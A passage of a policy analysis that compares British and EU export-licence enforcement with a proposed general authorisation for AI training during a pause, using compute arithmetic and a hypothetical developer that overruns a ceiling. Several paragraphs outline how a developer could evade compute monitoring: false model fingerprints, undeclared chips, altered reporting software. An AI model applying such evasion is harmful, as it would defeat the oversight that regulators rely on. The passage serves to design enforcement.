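It is unclear how often member states use this power, and a lower threshold doesn't necessarily lead to more bans. British ministers could also act quickly under their general powers, but the UK suspends very few users. Officials need evidence soon enough to form a suspicion, and must be willing to stop a company's business before they can prove their case.

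### How long an ordinary suspension takes

The British sequence is slow even when every step happens on schedule. Suppose an inspector visits the camera maker on 1 January 2027 and finds nothing wrong, and the firm starts shipping to Malaysia the next day. If inspections are yearly, the inspector finds the breach in January 2028 and sends a letter. The repeat inspection takes place between July and September. If the firm is still shipping to Malaysia, the ECJU suspends its licence 18 to 20 months after the breach began.

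If the breach instead starts at a random point between two inspections, the average delay before suspension is 12 to 14 months. Revocation takes at least three months more. These figures are optimistic because they assume that inspections are yearly and that the inspector finds the breach at the first opportunity. Some sites go years without an inspection. With one every three years, the longest delay before suspension would be 42 to 44 months.

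A firm that breaks the terms once and then stops will never be suspended by this route. That is sensible for an honest exporter, but during a pause a developer might want only one unlawful training run.

The delay is also very long compared with an AI training run. At the rate used earlier, 160 H100 chips perform about 10²³ FLOP a week. In 18 months they could perform 7.8×10²⁴, more than seven times the draft international agreement's threshold for prohibiting training and over twice the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3. A developer with a fairly small cluster could therefore start a prohibited run the day after an inspection, finish it, and have a year to use the model before an ordinary suspension took effect.

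### What should trigger a suspension of training

An authority for AI training should follow the British approach to poor records. A developer that files a report late or loses a log should get a letter, a deadline and another inspection, but after one month rather than six. Most developers will correct the problem, as most exporters do, and officials would soon lose support if they stopped a laboratory's work over a typing mistake.

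One breach should be enough when a run goes outside the permitted class, and officials should be able to act on reasonable suspicion, as EU authorities can. The suspicion should rest on something specific, such as usage logs showing more compute than declared, a starting model whose fingerprint matches nothing on the published list, chips the developer can't account for, or a refusal to let inspectors in.

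The main danger of acting on suspicion is false alarms. At the error rate assumed earlier, a busy developer would face about four false flags a year. If each led to a three-month suspension, the developer could spend the entire year suspended without having done anything wrong. The severity of the response therefore has to depend on the strength of the evidence.

| What officials find | What stops | How the developer resumes |
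|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete records | Nothing at first | It corrects them before a repeat inspection |
| An automatic check flags a run | That run | An official clears it, normally within two working days |
| Specific grounds to suspect a run outside the class, or a hidden one | All training by the developer and its corporate group | Inspectors account for the run and the chips |
| Proof of deliberate concealment | All training, by revocation | It applies afresh after several years, if at all |

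A flagged run can usually resume from its last saved copy, so a two-day stop loses little more than two days of computer time. Suspending a whole developer is far more serious, and the developer should have a right to a hearing within days. If officials can't produce solid evidence within, say, 30 days, the suspension should lapse. Without such a limit, a government could use suspicion to hold back a company it disliked, or a foreign-owned one.

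### How fast officials would have to act

The time available depends on how many chips the developer has. Suppose a run passes the specimen class's ceiling of 10²³ FLOP and keeps going towards 10²⁴, where the draft agreement prohibits training outright. It has 9×10²³ FLOP left to perform. One H100 manages about 6.25×10²⁰ a week, so the time in weeks is

T = (9×10²³) / (6.25×10²⁰ × N) = 1,440 / N,

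where N is the number of chips.

| Chips in use | Time between the ceiling and the prohibited level |
|---|---|
| 160 | 9 weeks |
| 1,600 | About 6 days |
| 16,000 | About 15 hours |

With 160 chips, a monthly compliance report would probably be enough for officials to notice and intervene. With 1,600, they would need daily figures and someone with authority to act the same day. With 16,000, a run would take about 17 hours to reach the prohibited level. It could start on Friday evening and pass that level before anyone returned to work on Monday, which is too fast for any procedure built on letters and hearings.

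One answer is to make training at large sites stop unless the authority's system renews the permission every few hours. This would require tamper-resistant controls on the chips or in the data centre, and a fault in the authority's system could halt lawful work across a whole country. A simpler answer is to cap the chips a developer may use under a general authorisation at perhaps 1,600, and to require individual approval and resident inspectors for anything bigger. The cap would be crude, but it would give officials several days to react with tools that already exist. It would have to apply to a whole corporate group, because otherwise a company could divide one cluster among ten subsidiaries.

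The table assumes that the developer reports its computing honestly while the run is under way. If the developer hides the run, the delay before suspension depends on how soon officials detect the run through inspections, snapshots from the chips or whistleblowers.

### What a suspension would cover

A suspension should cover everything the developer does under the general authorisation, in every participating state. Britain's practice of suspending one licence at a time would make little sense here. A camera maker's OGELs cover different goods and destinations, so a failure under one doesn't necessarily make the others unsafe. But a developer can use the same chips, staff and code for any kind of training run. If officials suspended only its permission to train on road scenes, it could declare its next run as a weather model.

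Some suspended developers could still apply for individual approval, much as suspended exporters can still apply for a SIEL. This would suit a company that had exceeded the ceiling through bad planning and admitted it. An inspector would review each proposed run and monitor it, and the company could rebuild its record. Individual approval would be a poor idea for a developer suspected of hiding a run, because an approved run would give it an innocent reason to keep its chips busy.

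Suspension would also have to cover the model. When the ECJU suspends an exporter, it stops future shipments but cannot recover goods already sent. An AI authority is better placed, because the model from the suspect run is usually still on the developer's own computers. The developer should stop using the model, seal a copy for inspectors and preserve all its logs. If it has already released the parameters, suspension cannot recover them, which is a strong reason for the specimen class to require separate permission before a developer supplies them to anyone.

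The hardest case is a developer that also runs existing models for millions of customers. If a suspension switched off those services too, it would disrupt hospitals, schools and businesses that had done nothing wrong. Officials would be very reluctant to order it, so the threat would do little to deter developers. It would be better to let the services continue and have inspectors watch the chips closely, although the developer might still hide training among its ordinary work.

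Finally, the authority should publish every suspension, with the date, the clause that the developer broke and how officials found out. It should list revocations and voluntary surrenders separately. It should also tell the other participating states at once, as EU authorities tell one another, so that a suspended developer couldn't rent chips in one of them. Governments in a pause would be watching whether their rivals enforced the rules, and a total alone, such as three suspensions in three years, wouldn't show them whether developers had complied or officials had ignored violations.

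## Changing or withdrawing the whole class

A suspension takes a general licence away from one exporter that broke its terms, as the ECJU may eventually do to the camera maker in Leeds if it keeps shipping to Malaysia. Ministers can also change the licence itself, which gives or removes the same permission for every user, however well each has behaved. For example, if South Korea became too risky, the ECJU could delete it from the June 2026 OGEL, and every registered exporter would immediately lose permission to ship there under that licence.

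### How ministers change a licence

The Secretary of State for Business and Trade grants OGELs under the Export Control Order 2008, and an official may sign them on the minister's behalf. One of them, the Department for Business and Trade's *Open General Export Licence (Exports in Support of Joint Strike Fighter)* (2024), covers parts for the F-35 fighter. It reserves the minister's power to vary or withdraw licences at any time, and Parliament doesn't vote on the change.

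The general authorisations that Britain inherited from EU law take longer to change because they are part of legislation. The ECJU wants to abolish GEA001, the British version of EU001, because the June OGEL has replaced it. According to the notice reproduced by Mr. Sanctions, the ECJU had to lay regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026 for a change due on 1 December.

Ministers use the quicker power often. *2025 Export Control Highlights* (2026), by the trade adviser Steve Berry, summarises all 34 notices to exporters that the ECJU issued in 2025. Twelve of them announce a new, altered or revoked general licence. Many of the changes are technical. In May the ECJU removed naval nuclear propulsion equipment from 13 military licences. In April it changed the oil and gas licence twice, the second time to put back the UK continental shelf, which the first change had evidently dropped.

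Ministers also widen licences. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU)'s *NTE 2026/05* (2026) added Turkey to the licence for the Typhoon fighter on 11 March 2026, about four and a half months after Turkey agreed to buy 20 of the aircraft. It also tightened the terms by requiring exporters to enter their licence reference on customs declarations. Later in the year, the ECJU extended its licence for the next British, Japanese and Italian combat aircraft to countries in the supply chain. On 14 October, the UK government announced the wider expansion of military and dual-use OGELs.

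### How long it takes to remove a destination

| Destination | Likely trigger | Change to the licences | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Taliban enter Kabul, 15 August 2021 | Removed from five, 18 August 2021 | 3 days |
| Russia | Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Removed from nine, 28 February 2022 | 4 days |
| Belarus | The same invasion | Removed from nine, 9 March 2022 | 13 days |
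| Rwanda | Rebels capture Goma, late January 2025 | Removed from four, February 2025 | Under 5 weeks |
| Israel | War in Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Direct supply of F-35 parts barred, 2 September 2024 | Almost 11 months |

These changes were slightly smaller than the number of licences suggests, because the five in the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2021/10* (2021) cover only three kinds of permission, two of them in two versions. Exporters could also still apply for a SIEL for Afghanistan. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2021/11* (2021) reports that the unit then reviewed the individual licences it had already issued for the country and revoked those that no longer met its criteria.

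Ministers went further with Russia, suspending every existing licence for dual-use exports there and ceasing to approve new ones (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2022/03*, 2022). Action on Belarus came nine days later. Officials first reassessed the relevant licences against the published criteria (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2022/06*, 2022), which may explain the delay.

The length of the delay for Rwanda depends heavily on which event it is measured from. In its annual report, the UK Government gives no reason for the change, but the likely one is Rwanda's support for the M23 rebels, who captured the Congolese city of Goma in late January 2025. UN experts had been reporting that support since 2022, and the ECJU acted more than two years after their first findings.

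In *Missing in Action* (2022), Anna Stavrianakis, a professor of international relations, argues that Britain usually restricts arms exports late, after violence has become extreme and outside pressure has grown. Her cases are Kashmir, Sri Lanka, Yemen and the Palestinian territories. Officials removed Afghanistan and Russia within days, but neither country was a British ally or an important market for British arms at the time. The table is therefore consistent with her further argument that exporting states restrain sales selectively, according to politics and the value of the market. It shows that officials can change a general licence within days, but it is weak evidence that they will do so when the change would affect an ally or an important market.

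### The F-35 licence

British companies make parts for the F-35, an American-led fighter jet that Israel flies. The companies supply factories in several countries and a shared pool of spares, so they often cannot tell which air force will receive a particular part.

On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 licences for Israel because it had concluded there was a clear risk that Israel might use the exports in serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza. Ministers accepted that this risk extended to F-35 parts. But they believed that withholding parts from Israel would disrupt the whole fleet, including NATO allies' aircraft, and so damage international security. They therefore made an exception to their own licensing criteria.

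The Department for Business and Trade put the exception into effect the same day by reissuing the F-35 licence and revoking the December 2020 version. The new licence bars exporters from sending parts to anyone in Israel for use there. But Israel remains on the list of approved customers, alongside Japan and South Korea, and a separate clause lets exporters supply a company in one listed country that will send the parts on to another. A British company can therefore no longer send a part directly to the Israeli air force, but it can send it to an American factory that will pass it on to them. On a literal reading, it can even supply a factory in Israel if the factory re-exports the part to another listed country.

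The foreword to the annual report for 2025 describes the suspension as stopping "all exports to the IDF" that might contribute to a breach. This description is hard to reconcile with a general licence that lets parts reach Israeli fighter jets through a third country. The licence is also an exception to the rule that every OGEL must be consistent with the criteria.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception in court. The High Court dismissed its case in June 2025, holding that the choice between supplying the programme and withdrawing from it was for ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters. The Court of Appeal left that ruling in place in November.

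Officials have since become stricter where they decide case by case. The government has suspended or refused more than 80 licences for items that Israel could use in Gaza, according to *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026). More than 50 of these are refusals since the original suspension, but F-35 parts remain largely exempt on national security grounds (Eichner, 2026). Meanwhile, ministers widened the F-35 licence in February 2025 by adding Greece.

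The case suggests that a government will narrow a general licence only until the change starts to hurt its allies. Defenders of the decision can fairly call this a sensible place to stop, since ministers had to weigh one serious harm against another. But the precedent is worrying for a pause on AI training. Ministers had identified a serious risk and had the legal power to withdraw the permission in full, but they kept most of it because so many others relied on it.

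A training authorisation could create a similar dependency through its list of permitted starting models. If thousands of developers built on one listed model and officials then found it dangerous, removing it would stop all their projects, including useful ones in medicine or engineering. Officials should list several comparable models for each purpose and limit how much the class depends on any one. They should also put each domain in a separate clause, so that they can close one without closing the others.

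### How the European Union divides the work

European Union institutions write general authorisations, but national authorities enforce them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, adopted the eight authorisations as part of Regulation (EU) 2021/821. The European Commission can amend some of the details through delegated acts, which normally take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. National authorities register the exporters, inspect them and punish breaches.

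The Commission may remove a destination that has come under an arms embargo. In an urgent case, the removal applies immediately and any objection comes afterwards. The Commission still did not remove Russia until early May 2022, about ten weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. The delay did little harm, because the Council had used sanctions law to ban most dual-use exports to Russia within two days of the invasion. But Russia had been under an EU arms embargo since 2014, and three of the eight authorisations still covered exports there in 2021. Those three excluded military uses, which reduced the danger but left exporters to work out who the real user was.

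Changes to the list of controlled items are slower still. The Commission's September 2026 update follows decisions international regimes made in 2025, according to The Brussels Times, so it came at least eight months later. Britain planned to adopt its own version on 1 December, at least eleven months after those decisions.

Enforcement varies because each member state sets its own penalties and runs its own inspections. National law also differs. The list of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) has separate decrees for Flanders and Wallonia, so an exporter in Belgium may face different rules depending on its region. A recital to the regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, calls for a mechanism that would let member states coordinate their responses to new risks. States already tell one another which exporters they have barred from using an authorisation,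 but a warning helps only if the state that sends it has inspected the exporter and taken action.

The European Commission has begun to gather evidence on how well this works through its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, part of an overall evaluation of the regulation. The most useful result would be comparable national figures on how many companies use each authorisation, how many of them receive inspection visits and how many lose the right to use it.

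### If a treaty body wrote the training class

An international pause would probably divide the work in a similar way, with a treaty body publishing the class and each government policing the developers on its territory. A common text would stop governments from competing to offer the loosest terms, but they could still compete by inspecting lightly. A developer with a choice of sites would then have reason to build its data centre in the country with the lightest inspections. The treaty body would therefore need comparable inspection figures from every state and the right to send its own observers.

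Governments should be free to impose stricter terms than those of the common class, but not looser ones. For example, if Japan thought that training on road scenes had become risky, it could withdraw permission for it at home without waiting for other governments.

The voting rule for changes would be the most important part of the treaty body's constitution. If the United States and China both had to agree before the body could narrow the class, either could protect a loophole that its own companies were exploiting. A safer rule would require both to agree before the body could widen the class, but let either one alone suspend a clause for 60 days. The clause would then come back into force unless the body's technical staff confirmed that it was dangerous.

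A government could abuse this power by closing a domain in which its rival was ahead. Two rules would limit the damage: the closure would also bind the government's own developers, and a quota of perhaps two closures a year would give the government reason to save them for when it needed them. The risk of abuse would remain, but a lawful project can recover from a two-month delay, whereas the parties may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

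### Why a fixed compute ceiling becomes looser

Outside events forced most of the amendments described above. A training class would need amending even in a year without such events, because a fixed amount of compute produces better models as researchers improve network designs, choose cleaner data and waste fewer operations.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under three times a year. The estimate uses data up to 2023, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the current pace is probably faster.

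If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years a ceiling of C permits a model that would have needed

E = C × gᵗ

when officials wrote the class. The table applies this to the specimen ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | What the ceiling is worth after two years | Time until it is worth 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling needed after two years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
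| 3 | 9×10²³ | 2.1 years | 1.1×10²² |
| 5 | 2.5×10²⁴ | 1.4 years | 4×10²¹ |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 1 year | 10²¹ |

At the slowest of these rates, a lawful run two years later would be almost as powerful as one the draft international agreement would have prohibited outright at the start. At a gain of ten times a year, a lawful run would match DeepSeek's V3 after about 18 months.

A pause might slow this down, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in very large runs and the draft agreement would limit developers in its monitored band to approved techniques. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale, so they would do less for a run of 10²³ FLOP. But small experiments would continue, and the frontier companies would start the pause with unpublished methods, so the ceiling might be looser for them from the first day than officials intended.

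The treaty body could respond by lowering the ceiling on a published schedule, dividing it by three every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. If methods improved at that rate, a developer using the latest ones could always train a model as good as those it could have trained the year before. Universities and small companies that were slow to learn the new techniques would be limited to weaker models.

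Lower ceilings are also harder to enforce. After about two years, the limit would be close to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can perform in around a week. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden cluster of several thousand chips, but they could easily miss 16 chips in two office servers. The threshold for giving notice of a run would also have to fall, so developers would file more notices. A falling ceiling could therefore keep the class safe for a few years at most. After that, officials would have to rely more heavily on capability tests and limits on data, or close the class.

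### Expiry dates, reviews and emergency changes

Most OGELs have no end date, so they stay in force unless officials act, and some of their terms become outdated. The F-35 licence of September 2024 still lists Turkey as a partner nation, five years after the United States removed it from the programme, although officials may have kept Turkey on the list deliberately.

A licence with an expiry date ends unless the government renews it, but governments can renew a licence without much thought. Ministers published a general licence for certain software and technology under the Russia sanctions in July 2025, then extended it in October to 17 April 2026. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Notice to exporters 2026/08* (2026) extended it again on 1 April, 16 days before it was due to lapse. Repeated renewals may be justified, but they leave users unsure until shortly before the expiry date whether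 the licence will continue.

Under the F-35 licence, an individual exporter that doesn't use the licence for 24 months automatically loses its registration and must register again. For AI, a shorter version of this rule would be an easy way to remove developers that had stopped training and keep the authority's list of sites current.

A scheduled review is less strict than an expiry date because the permission remains in force if the reviewers are late or cannot agree. It is therefore a poor safeguard for a compute ceiling. If the body postponed its review by a year, the ceiling would become three times looser under the slowest assumption in the table. Reviews suit the class's rules that go out of date slowly, such as those on record-keeping.

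Emergency changes need a procedure that lets the regulator act first and consult afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one for its November 2026 rule on advanced chips, which it scheduled to take effect on publication, followed by 60 days for comments. The rule also lets the US Commerce Secretary add to its list of five high-risk countries. The bureau can be much slower to remove old rules. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind an earlier rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which it had never enforced, but it formally removed the text only 18 months later.

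Officials can make mistakes when they amend a text quickly, as the corrected oil and gas licence shows. An emergency change to the training class should therefore lapse after about 90 days unless the treaty body confirms it.

The best arrangement would probably combine the three:

- The compute ceiling and the list of starting models expire every six months unless the treaty body renews them.
- The body reviews everything else once a year.
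- Its technical staff can close any clause immediately if they find evidence of danger.

Six months is short for export control, where a change to the control list can take longer to reach national law. But a tenfold yearly gain would make the ceiling about three times looser in that period, and officials could set it low enough at the start to allow for that.

### Runs that have already started

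What happens to exporters when a licence closes depends on the reason. When Afghanistan became dangerous, they lost the permission immediately. The closure of GEA001 is administrative, so the ECJU planned to let companies registered on 1 December 2026 use it until 1 April 2027. The ECJU stopped issuing new OIELs for cryptographic products on 1 December but let holders keep using the ones they had, according to Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026).

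A training authority should make the same distinction, but with much shorter periods. In the four months that GEA001 users have to switch, a developer with 160 H100s could complete 17 runs at the specimen ceiling. The cut-off should also depend on when a run started. If it depended on registration, as it does for GEA001, every registered developer could keep starting new runs until the last day.

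When officials lower the ceiling because methods have improved, they could reasonably let existing runs continue for up to 14 days. A developer with 160 chips could finish any run in the class in that time. A developer with only 16 chips needs about ten weeks for a run at the ceiling, so it might have to stop partway and apply for individual approval to continue.

Officials should announce such a change and bar new runs at the same time, because developers would rush to start runs during any gap. A developer should have to prove that training was already under way by providing the chips' logs and a saved copy of the partly trained model. Having filed a notice beforehand should not count as a start.

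If officials close a clause because they have found a danger, every affected run should stop at once. The developer would seal the partly trained model, as it would during a suspension, until inspectors decided what to do with it. The software that files notices could refuse to register new runs under the closed clause and send the stop order to the engineers responsible for current ones. A 13-day delay, as with Belarus, would be too long, since 160 chips could finish a run and start another in that time.

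Honest developers would lose money through no fault of their own, so the authority should compensate them. The sums are manageable. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, a full week on 160 chips costs about $67,000, and compensating a few hundred interrupted runs would cost the authority tens of millions of dollars at most. Compensation would also give developers less reason to lobby against a closure or conceal a run.

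Closing a clause does not affect models that developers have already finished under it, which may be as dangerous as those the closure prevents. The authority should be able to order developers to stop using these models and should remove them from the list of permitted starting models. The order might come too late for any model that the developer had already shared with permission.

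## Could frontier developers train on these terms?

The safety of a general training authorisation would depend largely on how soon officials found a run outside the class and what they could still do about it. In a hypothetical two-year example, a developer called Harrow Labs trains under the specimen class, which permits runs of up to 10²³ FLOP on fixed data from listed domains.

### Two years at Harrow Labs

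Every number about Harrow and its regulator is assumed:

- Harrow registers 160 H100 chips, which together perform 10²³ FLOP a week. They serve customers between training runs.
- It plans a run every 18 days, or 40 in two years. Each should last six days and use about 8.6×10²² FLOP.
- Run 12 starts on day 199. The engineers let it continue because the model is still improving. It passes the ceiling at the end of day 205 and, unless someone stops it, finishes on day 216 after 2.6×10²³ FLOP.
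- Renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, so a six-day run costs $57,600.
- A day's work costs $1,000 on either side, and each inspection takes Harrow and the authority ten days' work apiece.
- A suspension lasts 90 days.

#### On UK terms

Harrow registers on day 1 and starts training. An inspector visits on day 365, asks for a list of the 20 runs finished so far and picks five to examine. Suppose run 12 is one of the five, a one-in-four chance. Harrow has finished eight more runs since run 12. In a warning letter, the inspector tells Harrow to seal the model from run 12 and to have a second engineer check the compute of every run each day. Harrow keeps its permission and continues training.

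The inspector returns on day 576, about seven months later. Harrow has sealed the model and kept every later run under the ceiling, but it never introduced the daily checks. Under the June 2026 OGEL, the Export Control Joint Unit may suspend an exporter that doesn't take the steps in a warning letter on time, and may extend the suspension until the exporter shows that it complies. The authority likewise suspends Harrow, which has finished 20 runs since run 12. Harrow cancels the next five runs and resumes on day 667.

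The authority has therefore suspended Harrow over a missing procedure. If Harrow had introduced the checks, it would have received only a letter about run 12. The OGEL also allows suspension while an exporter is under criminal investigation, so officials could have acted on day 365, but only if they had already found run 12.

Harrow might have reported itself. According to the UK government, exporters made 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, and all four of that year's settlement offers resulted from these. British enforcement evidently relies heavily on self-reporting. Self-reporting works for a company that discovers an old mistake in its files, but engineers who chose to let a training run continue have much less reason to confess.

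#### With notices, live reporting and automatic suspension

Now suppose Harrow's software files a notice before each run and its chips report their compute every hour. If a run exceeds the ceiling, the authority's system stops it and suspends Harrow's other training until an official has reviewed the case.

Some of the technology for this is still at the research stage. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes chips that would count their own operations and stop working after a set number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", under which only authorised people or automated mechanisms could operate very large clusters. Until such chips exist, Harrow would have to report through ordinary monitoring software, which a determined cheat could alter.

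In this version, the system stops run 12 within an hour of it passing the ceiling. An official confirms the breach, and the suspension lasts until day 295. Harrow again cancels five runs.

| | UK terms | Notices, live reporting and automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Officials find the breach | Day 365, if the sample includes run 12 | Day 206 |
| Compute used by run 12 | 2.6×10²³ FLOP | Just over 10²³ FLOP |
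| Further runs finished before officials find it | 8 | 0 |
| Further runs finished before suspension | 20 | 0 |
| Runs cancelled | 5 | 5 |
| Cost to Harrow | About $319,000 | About $482,000 |
| Cost to the regulator | About $32,000 | About $132,000 |

In both versions, Harrow loses $288,000 of training time and spends $31,000 on registration and three inspections. Live reporting adds an assumed $150,000 for installation and upkeep. False alarms add about $13,000 if the system wrongly stops 2% of lawful runs for two days each. The regulator spends $32,000 on inspections, calls and letters in both versions. In the second, it also pays $100,000 for Harrow's share of a $10 million monitoring system that covers 100 developers.

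The faster system therefore costs the two sides about $263,000 more and suspends Harrow a year earlier. An honest developer of the same size would pay about 6.5% on top of the $2.3 million it spends on training chips. That seems a reasonable price for being allowed to train without waiting for approval.

But hourly compute reports catch run 12 only because it used too much compute. Suppose Harrow had secretly started it from a powerful model built before the pause and stopped after the usual six days. The reports would have looked normal, and Harrow could have given the fingerprint of a listed model in its notice. An inspector would have to repeat part of the run from the saved copies to find the lie. If Harrow had used undeclared chips, the authority would have received no reports. Live reporting works very well against carelessness and opportunism, but officials still need inspectors and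 whistleblowers to catch planned deception.

### Does training meet the conditions that general licences rely on?

General licences work tolerably well for exports because of five conditions, and different kinds of training meet different ones.

| Condition | Small runs in a narrow domain | Small general text models | Frontier-scale runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials know the risk in advance | Yes | Partly | No |
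| Society can bear a single breach | Yes | Probably, under a low ceiling | No |
| Outsiders hold evidence of the activity | Weakly | Weakly | Yes, but mainly of the site |
| Individual approval is available instead | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet, but feasible |
| Losing the permission hurts the user | Usually | Usually for a small company | Only if the company loses more than this permission |

#### Risk known in advance

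The UK's Export Control Joint Unit added South Korea to its open general export licence for dual-use items after consistently approving individual exports there. There is much less evidence about AI training. Scher and colleagues judge that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, but add that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous one.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that training compute is too imprecise a measure of harm to be used for more than identifying models for closer scrutiny. A general authorisation would rely on it more heavily, because a run below the ceiling would receive no scrutiny before it started. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run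 it. Officials could therefore approve a class of modest models that developers later combine into something much more capable.

Restricting training to narrow data largely solves this problem. Weather models, for example, are unlikely to be able to design a pathogen, however cleverly someone combines them. For general text models, officials would have to rely on a low ceiling and frequent tests. Frontier-scale runs don't meet the condition, because developers start them largely to find out what a bigger model can do.

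#### A single breach that society can bear

One diverted camera does limited harm, but anyone who holds a trained model can copy it. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an employee could carry it out of the building on a memory stick. Suspending the licence would not recover that copy.

Released models are the extreme case. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that models are difficult to control once their parameters are openly released. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already in circulation, which is partly why they set a stricter ceiling on further training.

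A single breach could also affect later runs that look lawful. Harrow finished 20 runs between run 12 and its suspension. If it used the model from run 12 to write training text for any of them, sealing that model would not remove its influence on the models trained on that text. An authority should therefore trace everything a developer made with a suspect model.

Training meets this condition only if the worst model that a registered developer could plausibly produce would be tolerable. That might be true of run 12, at 2.6 times a cautious ceiling, but not of a run that a company disguised as lawful while training on 16,000 chips, ten times the cap suggested earlier.

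#### Evidence held by outsiders

Training produces no customs declaration and has no recipient who could contradict the developer. The nearest equivalents are electricity bills, cloud invoices and chip sales records.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. This is awkward for a general authorisation, because the small runs that are safest to permit are also the easiest to hide. Even at a large site, a satellite can show that a data centre is using power but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions.

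A treaty could create some of the missing records. The draft agreement would allow clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips. These records would do for chips roughly what customs declarations do for cameras, and they would include Harrow's 160 chips. A general training authorisation would be much safer inside such a system than as a stand-alone law.

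#### An individual route to fall back on

A suspended exporter may still apply for SIELs, as the June 2026 OGEL confirms, so officials can suspend a company without shutting it down. Individual approval also covers cases that don't fit well into a general class.

No government has an equivalent for training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain lacks statutory access to models, sufficient controls on training and powers to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body, depends on companies' cooperation. The United States has more practical experience. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, has completed more than 40 model assessments, and every major American frontier company takes part voluntarily.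 But testing an existing model is easier than judging one that a company only plans to train.

The number of applications would be manageable, at least for frontier runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. An office that received 20 applications a year could spend several weeks on each. A government should build this route before the general one, because officials would learn from individual decisions which runs are safe enough to stop reviewing.

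#### Penalties that matter to the user

A small weather company whose whole business fits within the class would fear losing its permission, but a frontier company could accept a loss like Harrow's $288,000 in training time as the cost of a useful experiment.

Because there are few frontier developers, an authority could place permanent inspectors at each one, which the ECJU could never do with thousands of exporters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose auditors with extensive access inside AI companies for much the same purpose in *How to pace the US frontier*. But the small number also makes each company harder to close, because many customers depend on it. Most of the leading developers are also American or Chinese, so other countries could do little to punish them.

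Penalties between states are weaker still. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers may have no means of shutting down each other's AI development, and concludes that they would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government in that position might well prefer a foreign complaint to suspending its own best company.

The penalty therefore has to affect more than training runs within the class. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in regulation. An authority could also bar a developer that concealed a run from receiving individual approval for a year. Either penalty would matter far more to a frontier company than losing the right to train small models.

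### The case for a general authorisation

Nobody appears to have argued for a general licence for AI training, but several arguments about licensing support one. The most persuasive is that most governments have few people who can review training runs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) holds that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. If reviewers also had to approve every weather model, they would have less time for the runs that might be dangerous.

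A government could hire more people to review every training run, and there is some evidence that review on a large scale is possible. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which checks foreign students and researchers before they begin work in sensitive fields, approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused clearance 1,343 times. But reviewing a small weather-model run in advance would delay it while telling the official little beyond what is in the developer's declaration, which software can check in seconds.

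Speed and predictability also matter more in research than in most exports. Researchers often choose the next experiment after seeing the last result, and waiting four weeks for approval each time would turn a month's work into a year's. Under a published class, they can tell in advance which experiments are lawful. Critics fairly object that predictable rules also help cheats plan. Random inspections and tests that developers haven't seen would make planning less certain for cheats, without making honest users guess what the law permits.

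A general authorisation could also be fairer to small developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory risk assessments and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Whether or not he is right, large companies can employ whole departments to prepare applications, which universities can't do. A published class gives both the same terms. The $150,000 cost of live reporting would partly undo this advantage for university groups, so the authority should lend small users the equipment or pay for it.

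Finally, a pause that permits useful work may last longer. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. Governments will also find it easier to defend the halt on frontier training if they can point to better forecasts and medical tools. This supports allowing some training, but doesn't show that a general licence is the best way to allow it.

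### The case for approval before every run

Advocates of approval want officials to act before there is a model to steal or copy. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer would submit its planned architecture and training data and state exactly how much compute it would use. A board could reject the project at several stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), drawing on the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, also favours requiring a safety case before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument that a model will be safe to release. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and ask applicants for detailed plans to reduce the risks.

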